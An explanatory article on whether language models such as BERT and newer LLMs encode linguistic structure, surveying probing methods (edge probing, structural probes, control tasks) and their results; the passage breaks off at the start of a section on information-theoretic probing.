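# The rediscovery hypothesis: do language models recover the linguistic structure that probes find?

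## What does the rediscovery hypothesis claim?

The rediscovery hypothesis is that language models, which learn only to predict words, come to represent the regularities that linguists describe in grammars, such as parts of speech, phrases and the link between a verb and its subject. Nobody builds these categories into the models. Most of the evidence for the hypothesis comes from probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict linguistic labels from a model's internal numbers. The hypothesis belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for human language.

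### How a language model turns a sentence into vectors

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Strictly speaking, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but most tokens in English are whole words.

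This stage of training, called pretraining, needs only text. The model predicts a token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the token that actually occurs gets a higher probability next time. The penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct token. If the text above continues with "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If it continues with "that", the penalty is about 2.53 nats. The average penalty over a text is the language-modelling loss, or cross-entropy, and a lower loss means better prediction.

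Most language models in use today are causal: they predict each token from the tokens to its left. A masked language model predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. The best-known masked model is BERT, which Google released in 2018, and it dominates the literature on this subject. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in language models and found that BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. (BERT's training included a second exercise, judging whether one sentence follows another, so it did not learn from word prediction alone. Its successor RoBERTa dropped that exercise.)

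To turn input words into output probabilities, the model computes a series of vectors, each a list of typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. At layer 0, each token's vector depends on the token, not its neighbours, so "keys" starts with much the same vector in a sentence about pianos as in one about doors. Each later layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors, mixing in information from other tokens. The standard BERT models have 12 or 24 such layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its representation, and researchers look for grammar in these representations.

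There is reason to expect a language model to learn some grammar, because grammar helps predict the next word. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", not "is", because it agrees with "keys" rather than with the nearest noun, "cabinet". A model that gets many such cases right has a lower loss than one that relies on the nearest noun. But the model may not represent a subject in anything like the linguist's sense, since a simpler statistical cue might be enough to choose the right verb form.

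### How linguists annotate the same sentence

Linguists label sentences according to a written scheme, and others then measure models against the labelled text.

The oldest labels are parts of speech. Jurafsky and Martin trace them to a sketch of Greek grammar from about 100 BC, usually attributed to Dionysius Thrax, which lists eight. A widely used modern list, from Universal Dependencies (UD), has 17. UD is an open project that aims to make annotation consistent across languages (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020, *Universal Dependencies v2*). Its part-of-speech (POS) tags for "The keys to the cabinet are here" are, in order, determiner, noun, adposition (a category that includes prepositions), determiner, noun, auxiliary and adverb.

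There are two common ways to describe structure above the level of the word. One groups words into constituents, which are phrases nested inside other phrases. "The cabinet" is a noun phrase inside the prepositional phrase "to the cabinet", which is inside the larger noun phrase "the keys to the cabinet". The other links words directly in a dependency tree, where one word is the root and every other word depends on exactly one word, called its head. A collection of sentences with either kind of analysis is a treebank. Human annotators draw the trees or correct the output of an automatic parser. Jurafsky and Martin report that the UD project now has almost 200 treebanks in more than 100 languages.

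The UD tree of the example sentence looks like this, with each word indented beneath its head:

```
here  (adverb, root)
├── keys  (noun, subject of "here")
│   ├── The  (determiner of "keys")
│   └── cabinet  (noun, modifier of "keys")
│       ├── to  (preposition, case marker of "cabinet")
│       └── the  (determiner of "cabinet")
└── are  (auxiliary, copula of "here")
```

The seven words of "The keys to the cabinet are here" have six links in the tree: The–keys, keys–here, to–cabinet, the–cabinet, cabinet–keys and are–here. "Cabinet" is next to "are" in the sentence but three links away in the tree, while "keys" is four words away in the sentence but only two links away in the tree. The tree therefore puts "are" closer to "keys", the noun it agrees with, than to "cabinet".

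UD puts the predicate at the top of the tree, though many readers will expect the verb "are" there. It treats a form of "be" that merely joins a subject to its predicate as a copula, and attaches it to the predicate. The guideline page, Universal Dependencies' *cop*, analyzes "The light is on" the same way, with "on" as the root. UD generally makes content words the heads and attaches function words to them. This makes trees more alike across languages, because one language may use a preposition where another uses a word ending. Universal Dependencies' *Syntax* acknowledges that many versions of dependency grammar prefer the opposite. If the verb and the preposition were heads instead, "keys" would attach to "are", and "to" would attach to "keys". Ignoring direction, four of the six links would stay and two would change, although the English sentence would be the same.

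Other labels concern meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, discuss a line of sports reporting that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". Named-entity annotation marks "toronto" as an organisation because it refers to a team, not the city. Semantic-role annotation records who did what to whom, in this case that "he" beat "toronto". Coreference annotation groups expressions that refer to the same thing, so it would link "he" to an earlier mention of the player. Tenney and colleagues took most of their labels from OntoNotes 5.0, a corpus of English, Chinese and Arabic texts. According to *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the corpus contains both structural information and shallow semantics.

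### What a probe does

A probe predicts the linguists' labels from the model's vectors. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) sets out the procedure formally. The model *f* turns a sentence *x* into representations *f_l(x)* at each layer *l*. The probe *g*, a much smaller function, maps those representations to a label *z*. For parts of speech, *g* takes the vector for "keys" and should return "noun". For dependencies, it can take the vectors for "cabinet" and "keys" and should return the relation between them. The researcher trains *g* on sentences with known labels, then scores it on sentences not used in training. Belinkov traces the method to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on fixed word vectors. Others soon extended it to translation systems and sentence encoders.

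The model's parameters stay frozen while the probe trains, so only the probe learns from the labels. Researchers usually adapted BERT to a task by continuing to train the whole network on that task. Had Tenney and colleagues done so, BERT could have changed its representations to suit the tagging task, and a good score would have reflected that training. Their probe also sees only the vectors of the words being labeled, so any information it gets about the rest of the sentence must come through the model.

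Researchers agree less on what a good score means than on the procedure. Belinkov notes that they have taken it to show the quality of the representations, their readability, or how easily a property can be extracted from them, often without defining these terms. One more precise interpretation treats the probe as an estimate of mutual information, which is how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the label. Even this interpretation concerns only the vectors and the labels, and leaves out the model's own task of predicting words.

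### Two definitions under one name

The word "rediscovery" comes from the title of Tenney and colleagues' paper. Older NLP systems worked as a pipeline of separate programs. One tagged the parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, assigned semantic roles and resolved coreference. Tenney and colleagues asked whether models like BERT learn abstractions of this kind or merely model complicated co-occurrence statistics. They reported that information for each step appears in BERT's layers in roughly the traditional order. Their paper is more cautious than its title, and in a paragraph on limitations they warn that observing a pattern with a probe "does not tell us how it is used".

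Two years later, in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) named a hypothesis after the verb and stated it in two ways. In the introduction, the hypothesis is that the patterns a model finds while learning to predict words "correlate with the human-defined linguistic regularity". In the abstract, it is that linguistic knowledge is "a necessary condition for the good performance of modern language models".

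The necessity claim is much stronger than the correlation claim, because it also covers models that nobody has built. Suppose that every good model carries part-of-speech information, but only because large networks have spare capacity and the information is easy to pick up from text. The correlation would hold, but the necessity claim would be false. Nikoulina and colleagues raise this possibility, asking whether rediscovery is mandatory or a side effect of models having more parameters than their task requires. They approach the question first by experiment, removing parameters from models and probing what remains, and then with a theorem about removing linguistic information.

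For the proof, the hypothesis is stated slightly differently, as the claim that models without linguistic knowledge "cannot perform at their best". This is weaker than claiming that they cannot perform well, because a model could lose a little accuracy by missing some grammatical distinction and still predict words very well.

The paper defines the amount of linguistic knowledge in a set of vectors as the score that probes reach on them. It acknowledges that this sidesteps the question of whether tags and trees describe what human speakers know. The definition is reasonable for comparing models of the same shape, which is how the paper uses it, but it makes every doubt about probes a doubt about the paper's measure of knowledge.

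### Four claims to keep apart

Much of the disagreement about rediscovery is easier to follow once the word is broken into four claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that linguistic structure is recoverable. For the example sentence, this means that a probe can work out from the vectors that "cabinet" depends on "keys". Probe scores on new sentences test this claim directly, provided that a suitable comparison shows how much of the score the probe could have achieved by itself. The comparison matters because, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests, a powerful probe might recover the property from surface patterns or by memorising, in which case the knowledge was never in the representations.

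A stronger claim is that the structure is organised as linguists organise it, in the same categories and, in Tenney and colleagues' version, the same order. An ordinary probe is poor evidence for this claim because its designer fixes the possible answers in advance. A classifier with 17 outputs will return one of 17 tags whatever distinctions the vectors contain. Tagging schemes also differ from one another and change over time. Nikoulina and colleagues used English tagsets of 17, 50 and 48 labels, and the second version of UD extended the auxiliary tag to copulas such as "are". Better evidence would come from groupings that researchers find in the vectors without supplying labels, and from comparing the layers at which different kinds of information emerge.

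Another claim is that the model uses the structure when it predicts words. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports that Harding proposed separate criteria for a representation in 2023. The activations must carry information about a property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. A probe can test only the first criterion. Testing for use requires a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes a representation inside the model and observes how the output changes. For example, if altering the representation that marks "keys" as plural makes "is" more probable than "are", the model was relying on that representation.

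A probe can recover information that a model does not use. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, examined 32 open-weight models and found that syntactic features extracted by probing did not predict how well the models did on tests of English syntax. Probe scores are therefore a poor measure of grammatical competence, though the result does not prove that the models ignore syntax. Researchers have tested recovery more often than use. Graichen and colleagues found that 85% of 147 studies involving probes reported recovering syntactic information, which may partly reflect a tendency to publish positive results. Only 19% of the studies in their review intervened on a model.

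The most ambitious claim is that good word prediction requires linguistic structure. Researchers can try to prove this mathematically or test it by erasure, which means changing a model's representations so that nothing can predict a chosen property from them, then measuring how much the loss rises. A rise in loss may show that the trained model depended on the property, but a different model trained without it from the start might have learned to make the same predictions another way. A single model that predicted words as well as other models without encoding any syntax would refute the claim, though successful probe results from the other models would remain valid.

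## What linguistic structure have probes found in language models?

Probes have recovered every kind of annotation described above, though some kinds much better than others. Later work followed two methods published in 2019. Edge probing predicts the label of a piece of structure that the researcher selects, while the structural probe reconstructs a whole dependency tree.

### Edge probing

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What Do You Learn from Context?*, put eight kinds of annotation into one format so that the same type of probe could handle them all. The researcher marks one or two spans (runs of consecutive words), and the probe returns a label. For example, in "Atmosphere is always fun", the spans are "Atmosphere" and "fun", and the correct label is "nominal subject". Part-of-speech labeling needs only one span. Tenney and colleagues later applied this method to BERT's layers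 in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*.

The probe first averages the word vectors in each span, using learned weights. If there are two spans, it joins the two averages end to end. A small neural network then assigns a probability to each possible label.

A probe can learn some labels from the word alone. For example, "the" is almost always a determiner. Tenney and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on layer-0 vectors, which do not depend on neighbouring words, and used its score as a baseline. The table compares this baseline with a probe given a weighted mix of all the layers of the 24-layer BERT-large. The score is F1, which combines the share of the probe's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds, and has a maximum of 100.

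| What the probe labels | Layer 0 only | All layers | Gap to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 74% |
| Constituents | 69.0 | 87.0 | 58% |
| Dependencies | 80.2 | 95.4 | 77% |
| Named entities | 91.8 | 96.5 | 57% |
| Semantic roles | 76.5 | 92.3 | 67% |
| Coreference, OntoNotes | 75.7 | 91.4 | 65% |
| Coreference, Winograd-style | 53.0 | 61.4 | 18% |
| Proto-roles, first dataset | 79.6 | 85.8 | 30% |
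| Proto-roles, second dataset | 81.6 | 84.1 | 14% |
| Relations between entities | 56.2 | 82.4 | 60% |

Context closes about three quarters of the gap for dependency labels. It helps far less with proto-roles, which are properties such as whether a participant was aware of the event. It helps little with Winograd-style coreference, where grammar alone does not determine what a pronoun refers to.

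Tenney and colleagues concluded that contextual vectors improve on plain word vectors mainly in syntax. This conclusion fits ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent networks, better than BERT-large. ELMo gained 8.7 points on OntoNotes coreference, while BERT-large gained 15.7, slightly more than it gained on dependencies. The large gain on relations between entities is also less impressive than it looks, because a single word such as "caused" often identifies the relation. A baseline probe that also received an unordered list of the words in the sentence achieved more than 70% of ELMo's gain on that task.

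Two further baselines show where ELMo's improvement came from. In one, the network above layer 0 had random weights, so it mixed information between words without having learned how. It beat the layer-0 baseline, but the trained weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's improvement. In the other, the probe also received the layer-0 vectors of the two words on each side. That closed 79% of the gap between the layer-0 baseline and ELMo on average, and the whole gap for constituents. Most of what ELMo adds on these tasks is therefore local information, but it also adds some information from more distant words. Its score on dependency labels fell by only 7 points between adjacent words and words eight tokens apart, while the baselines' scores dropped quickly.

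In edge probing, the researcher does the hardest part of parsing, which is finding each word's head. For "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are here", the researcher supplies "keys" as the head, and the probe only has to name the relation between the two words. A score of 95.4 therefore does not show that a probe could find the tree itself in BERT's vectors.

### How the structural probe finds a tree

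Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a probe could recover whole trees. Their method represents a tree by the distance between each pair of words, measured as the number of links on the path between them. Words at distance 1 are linked, so the 21 distances between the seven words of the example sentence determine its tree, except for the direction of the links.

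Vectors have distances between them too, but the distance between the vectors for "keys" and "here" reflects everything the model encodes about the two words, not only syntax. The probe therefore multiplies each vector by a matrix *B*, which can preserve some directions in the space and shrink others to nothing. The predicted distance between words *i* and *j*, whose vectors are *h_i* and *h_j*, is

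```
d_B(h_i, h_j)²  =  ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²  =  (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))
```

In other words, the probe subtracts one vector from the other, multiplies the difference by *B*, squares each number in the result and adds up the squares. The matrix is all that the probe learns, and the same matrix has to work for every sentence. Training looks for the *B* that minimises the error

```
Σ_s  (1/|s|²)  Σ_{i,j}  | d_T(w_i, w_j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |
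```

where *d_T* is the distance in the annotators' tree and |*s*| is the number of words in sentence *s*. Dividing by |*s*|² stops long sentences from dominating, since they contain many more pairs of words.

Hewitt and Manning found that matching the number of links to a squared distance worked better than matching it to the plain distance, but they left the reason open. Part of the reason is geometric. "Cabinet" has three neighbours in the tree, "keys", "to" and "the", each one step from "cabinet" and two steps from each other. No arrangement of points can have these numbers as plain distances. Two points that are 1 away from "cabinet" and 2 away from each other must lie on opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another.

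Squared distances avoid the problem. Suppose each link has its own axis, at right angles to all the others, and that crossing the link means moving one unit along that axis. Two words separated by *n* links then differ by 1 on *n* axes, and by Pythagoras's theorem their squared distance is exactly *n*. Six axes are enough for the example tree.

### A worked example

The probe outputs a distance for each pair of words, and a separate procedure turns these distances into a tree. It finds the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One way is to go through the pairs from the shortest distance to the longest and link two words only if the earlier links do not already connect them.

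Suppose that a probe produced these squared distances for "The keys to the cabinet are here". The numbers are invented.

| Pair | Links apart in the UD tree | Predicted squared distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the–cabinet | 1 | 0.8 | accept, correct |
| to–cabinet | 1 | 0.9 | accept, correct |
| are–here | 1 | 1.0 | accept, correct |
| The–keys | 1 | 1.1 | accept, correct |
| cabinet–keys | 1 | 1.5 | accept, correct |
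| to–the | 2 | 1.7 | reject, already connected |
| cabinet–are | 3 | 2.0 | accept, wrong |
| keys–here | 1 | 2.5 | reject, already connected |

The remaining 13 pairs all have distances above 2.0. After five links, the words form two groups, "The keys to the cabinet" and "are here". The shortest connection between the groups is from "cabinet" to "are", which completes the tree. The correct connection, from "keys" to "here", is longer and so isn't in the tree.

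The tree has five of the six correct links, so its UUAS is 5/6, or 0.83. Linking each word to the next would get three of the six. If the sentence were in the training data, the pair "keys" and "here" would add an error of |1 − 2.5| = 1.5, and "cabinet" and "are" would add |3 − 2.0| = 1.0. Training would adjust *B* to reduce such errors across the treebank.

The score also depends on the annotation scheme. If the annotators had made the verb and the preposition heads, the same predicted tree would have only four correct links, with no change in the model. A probe trained on such trees would, however, learn a different *B*. Hewitt and Manning saw their use of distances as a partial remedy, since representations can match the overall shape of the tree even if they encode a different head from the one the annotators chose.

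Real probes make much the same mistake as the invented one. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) gives "The keys to the cabinet are big" as a sentence where the probe tends to link both nouns to the verb. The researchers built 80,000 test sentences from templates, many with a noun between the subject and the verb. When a single prepositional phrase separated the two, the probe produced more wrong analyses than correct ones.

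An earlier demonstration in Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) looked more encouraging. It showed the distances that a probe on BERT-large predicted for four sentences with more and more nouns between subject and verb. The trees had errors, but the subject and verb stayed close together. The two results can both be right, since four sentences are only an illustration and Diego-Simón and colleagues found the problem somewhat milder in BERT-large, a masked model.

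### How much of the tree the probe recovers

Hewitt and Manning trained and tested their probes on Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank. They compared ELMo and BERT with four baselines that contain useful information about words but should not be able to parse. They also trained a second kind of probe, in which the squared length of a word's transformed vector, ‖*Bh_i*‖², approximates the word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the root. Depth gives the direction of a link, because the deeper of the two linked words is the dependent. In the table, the number after each model's name is the layer, and UUAS is a percentage.

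| Source of the prediction | UUAS | Correlation with true distances | Roots identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo 0, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3% |
| ELMo 0, averaged with nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| ELMo 0, passed through an untrained network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-base 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0% |
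| BERT-large 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| BERT-large 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1% |

The best BERT layer yields more than four links in five. The fair baseline is the untrained network, whose vectors already yield about three links in five, so training adds 17 to 23 percentage points. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees from the untrained network were mostly chains of neighbouring words with simple deviations, whereas the trees from ELMo and BERT recovered much of the real hierarchy.

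The syntactic information also fits in a small number of dimensions. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 dimensions, but limiting the transformed vectors to 64 or 128 did not lower the accuracy. With 64, the matrix *B* has about 65,000 entries instead of more than a million. ELMo and both versions of BERT needed about the same number of dimensions. Hewitt and Manning noted this but did not explain it.

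Structural probes also work on newer and larger models. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) reports 13 probes with a best UUAS of between 0.56 and 0.67 on the UD treebank of English web text. These scores are lower than BERT's in 2019, but they do not show that newer models have learned less syntax, because the models, the annotation scheme and the text all differ. The newer study used web text such as blogs and online reviews, while the BERT study used the Wall Street Journal. Agarwal and colleagues probed models of up to 8 billion parameters on Penn Treebank sentences. Even a version of T5 whose other layers mostly scored poorly had a best layer above 0.7.

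### Which links the probe misses

An average score over all dependencies hides large differences between types. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, scored each type separately for five models, from BERT-base to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. The probe did best on dependencies that involve a small, fixed set of words, such as those between a passive verb and its auxiliary or between the parts of a set phrase. It did worst on dependencies between clauses, such as the one from "burned" to "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven".

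Adverbial clauses like this one are about as common in the corpus as passive auxiliaries, yet the probe recovers far fewer of them, so rarity does not explain the difference. Vigneaux and colleagues found two better predictors: the number of words between the two linked words, and how varied the heads are. Accuracy falls steeply over the first few words of distance and then levels off. It is also lower for relations whose heads have very different vectors. The pattern held in all five models.

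Diego-Simón and colleagues tested how the distance between linked words affects probes on BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. They used simple sentences in which adverbs separated the subject from the verb, as in "The cat quickly and silently walks". Three intervening words reduced accuracy on the subject–verb link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell for links deep in the tree. In natural text, for words ten links below the root, the probe did no better than the model's raw vectors without any matrix *B*. Word predictability had little effect on accuracy.

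These errors could come from the probe or from the model. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that most links in the training data join adjacent words, which may bias the probe toward such links. The models might also encode long links in a way that no single matrix can extract, or not encode them at all. Still, the probes did far better overall than guesses based on word distance, so they pick up more than proximity.

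### Holmes: 59 models and 208 datasets

This evidence comes mostly from a few models and mostly concerns dependency trees. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) reviewed 274 probing studies and found that they covered models and tasks very unevenly. Researchers had tested BERT on 72% of the tasks, but had tested only 23% of the models on part-of-speech tagging, the most popular task.

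Holmes, a benchmark by Waldis and colleagues, covers much of this grid for English. It has 208 datasets on 66 linguistic phenomena, in five groups: morphology (the structure of words), syntax, semantics, reasoning (which includes negation) and discourse. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the last layer of each of 59 models with public weights, and repeated the training five times with different random seeds. The results varied little between seeds.

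The probes did better on morphology and syntax than on the other three groups, which agrees with the edge-probing results. Waldis and colleagues suggest that a word's grammatical properties often depend on its immediate neighbours, while the rhetorical relation between two distant passages depends on much more of the text. Comparing average scores across groups is risky, though, because some datasets are harder than others. For example, a probe that chooses between two labels will usually score higher than one that chooses among dozens.

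Comparisons between models on the same datasets are safer. Larger models generally did better, and the gains in morphology and syntax were especially clear in Pythia models with more than half a billion parameters. Among models of up to 220 million parameters, encoders, which use the words on both sides of a token, beat a competing model in 52% of comparisons, while decoders, which use only the preceding words, did so in 21%. On the most common words in the part-of-speech datasets, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a decoder, did not match the accuracy and stability of BERT, an encoder.

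A causal model is at a disadvantage in this test because it computes the vector for the first word of a sentence without information about the later words, which the first word's label may depend on. The choice of layer may add to the problem. Tenney and colleagues found that a mix of all layers beat the top layer by 1 to 3 points on average in GPT and BERT, and they cite earlier evidence that top layers can become too specialised in predicting the next word. A causal model may therefore contain grammatical information that Holmes does not measure.

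Instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow users' requests, had mixed effects. On average, it raised win rates by 10% for morphology and 5% for syntax but lowered them by 3% for semantics and 1% for discourse. The effects also varied widely between models, ranging from a loss of 8% to a gain of 41% for morphology.

### What 337 studies report together

The systematic review by Graichen and colleagues is broader still, covering work up to July 2025 on syntax in transformers, the type of network behind BERT and nearly all current language models. They screened 636 articles, kept 337 and recorded 3,074 results, along with the model, language, phenomenon and method for each.

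The 85% success rate is the share of the 147 probing studies that reported recovering syntactic information, whether the probe found most of the trees or only one grammatical feature. It does not measure the probes' average accuracy. The rest of the studies reported mixed results or failures. Apart from the publication bias already mentioned, the studies are not independent, since so many used the same few models and treebanks. A weakness shared by these resources would affect many of the successes at once.

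BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review. Of the articles, 69% cover only English and 91% include it. The focus on English matters because English marks much of its grammar through word order, so a probe that favours neighbouring words may do better in English than in a language with freer word order. Only 13% of the articles compare masked and causal models.

The clearest pattern concerns layers. In the 56 studies that identify where syntactic information was easiest to recover, the middle layers come first most often. Usually the studies found that syntax was stronger there, not that it was missing elsewhere. (Whether different kinds of information appear in a fixed order is a separate question.)

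The review also found that probing results did not match model behaviour. In tests of which sentences models prefer, the models did well on agreement and less well on phenomena that involve meaning, such as negation. Probing studies reported success about as often for both. If probe results were a good guide to what a model can do with its knowledge, these studies should have reported more failures on the harder phenomena.

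### From recovery to the model's own knowledge

There is strong evidence that probes can recover linguistic structure from language models. For English, simple probes can extract parts of speech, phrase labels and most dependency links from many different models, and do so much better than from word vectors or untrained networks. The models may contain more structure than the probes' scores show. Hewitt and Manning expected that a deep neural network would almost certainly parse more accurately than their probe, which they deliberately restricted to test a strict hypothesis about distances.

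But as Hewitt's post acknowledges, probing answers only the "proxy question" of whether the model encodes something in a form that the particular probe can extract. Control tasks with arbitrary labels measure how much a probe can learn by itself, and tests with nonsense words check whether the probe relies on word meanings instead of structure.

Even a correctly recovered link may be largely unrelated to the model's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues examined four difficult sets of minimal pairs from BLiMP, two on subject–verb agreement and two on sentences where a phrase such as "what" is far from the verb it belongs to. For each pair, they checked whether the probe found the crucial link and whether the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, while a coin toss would match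 the model's result about half the time.

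## Does a high probe score come from the model or from the probe?

A probe learns from labelled sentences, often tens of thousands, so it can pick up grammar that the model never learned. If the vector for "keys" only identified the word, a probe could still learn from its training labels that "keys" is a noun.

A tagger can find the right part of speech for most words from their identity alone. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, got 89.9% of the tags right in Wall Street Journal text without a language model, by giving each word the tag it had most often in the training sentences. If a model's vectors identify both a word and its neighbours, a probe can also learn combinations, for example that "play" is a noun after "the". Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that when vectors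 keep all the information in the sentence, "a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn *any* task" from them.

### Probes on untrained networks

One check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. The untrained versions of ELMo described above did surprisingly well in edge probing and with the structural probe. Zhang and Bowman examined this baseline more closely, using LSTMs, the kind of recurrent network in ELMo. They trained some networks as language models and left others at their random starting weights. They then trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on the vectors from each network.

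The probe predicted either part-of-speech tags or supertags, which describe how a word can combine with the words around it. The data contain 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,327 supertags, and a sentence's supertags largely determine its structure. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the best layer above the word vectors.

| Source of the prediction | POS, all probe data | POS, 1% of data | Supertags, all probe data | Supertags, 1% of data |
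|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent tag | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained network | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| Language model | 96.9 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the labelled sentences, the trained network beat the untrained one by only 3 points on parts of speech. With 1% of the sentences, the difference was 20 points, and the untrained network did worse than a method that gives each word its usual tag.

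Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorising combinations of neighbouring words, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained probes to name the word a few positions away, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. The untrained networks did better than every trained one. The language models' lead in tagging must therefore come from vectors that make grammatical class itself easier to learn, not from a better record of the neighbouring words.

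The baseline can also help identify patterns that training did not produce. In the untrained networks, the first layer scored about 3 points higher than the second on parts of speech, and several trained networks showed a similar gap, so a difference between layers may come from the architecture.

The strength of the baseline depends on which weights are random. Zhang and Bowman randomised everything, including the word vectors. Other researchers keep trained word vectors and randomise only the network above them, which gives the probe more information. *No Training Required* (2019) reports surprisingly good results on sentence classification from random encoders built on pretrained word vectors.

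### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang kept the trained network and changed the labels instead. In their control task for tagging, they gave each distinct word (word type) a random tag and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Keys" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence, and "cabinet" as a determiner. They drew the tags in the same proportions as in the real treebank. Because the tags are random, English grammar doesn't help with this task. The probe has to identify the word from its vector and memorize its tag, and it can only guess the tags of words that never occurred in training.

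A control task gives each word type one random label, which all occurrences of the word share. If each occurrence had its own random label, no probe could predict the labels in new sentences. Control accuracy would then stay at chance for both large and small probes, and would not measure their capacity to memorise. Brief accounts often omit that the label is fixed for each word type. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), for example, describes a control task only as one that assigns random labels to inputs.

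Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for finding each word's head. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. If "keys" was assigned the third rule, its head in "The keys to the cabinet are here" would be "here".

Selectivity is accuracy on the linguistic task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for the first layer of ELMo above the word vectors, with these results:

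| Task and probe | Linguistic accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Heads, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Heads, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Heads, two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

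A linear probe scores each tag by a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and a bilinear probe scores each pair of words using a single matrix. For tagging, adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises the linguistic score by only 0.1 points but the control score by more than 21, so nearly all of the extra capacity is unnecessary for the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, is the usual way to restrain such probes, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

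Finding heads is a harder case because larger probes do gain accuracy. The vectors may encode part of the tree in a form that a single matrix cannot extract, or the probe may be doing some of the parsing. Hewitt and Liang lean towards the first explanation and accept that a researcher may sometimes want the larger probe.

In Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiments, the larger probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the treebank tags as singular. They hypothesize that the probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a name separately, then combined them into a distinction that was not in the vectors. The linear probe made this mistake less often but was worse at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment".

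Selectivity changed how ELMo's two layers compared. Several earlier studies had found more part-of-speech information in layer 1. These are the figures for the linear probe, with an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors for comparison:

| Vectors | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
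| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 2 has the highest selectivity of the three, although its accuracy is slightly lower than layer 1's and barely higher than the untrained network's. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from layer 2, so a probe there has to rely more on what the network has learned about grammar. That is plausible, but layer 2's higher selectivity comes entirely from its lower score on the control task, so it does not show that layer 2 contains more information about parts of speech.

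Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks as tasks that only the probe itself can learn, but the control score also depends on the vectors. *Probing via Prompting* also reports that control accuracy fell substantially with each of three probing methods when a random model replaced the trained one. A control score therefore measures how well a particular probe can memorise words from particular vectors. It is more useful for comparing probes on the same vectors than for comparing layers or models.

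### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too strong. They start from the view that probing estimates mutual information. If *T* is the tag and *R* the representation, this is

```
I(T; R)  =  H(T) − H(T | R)
```

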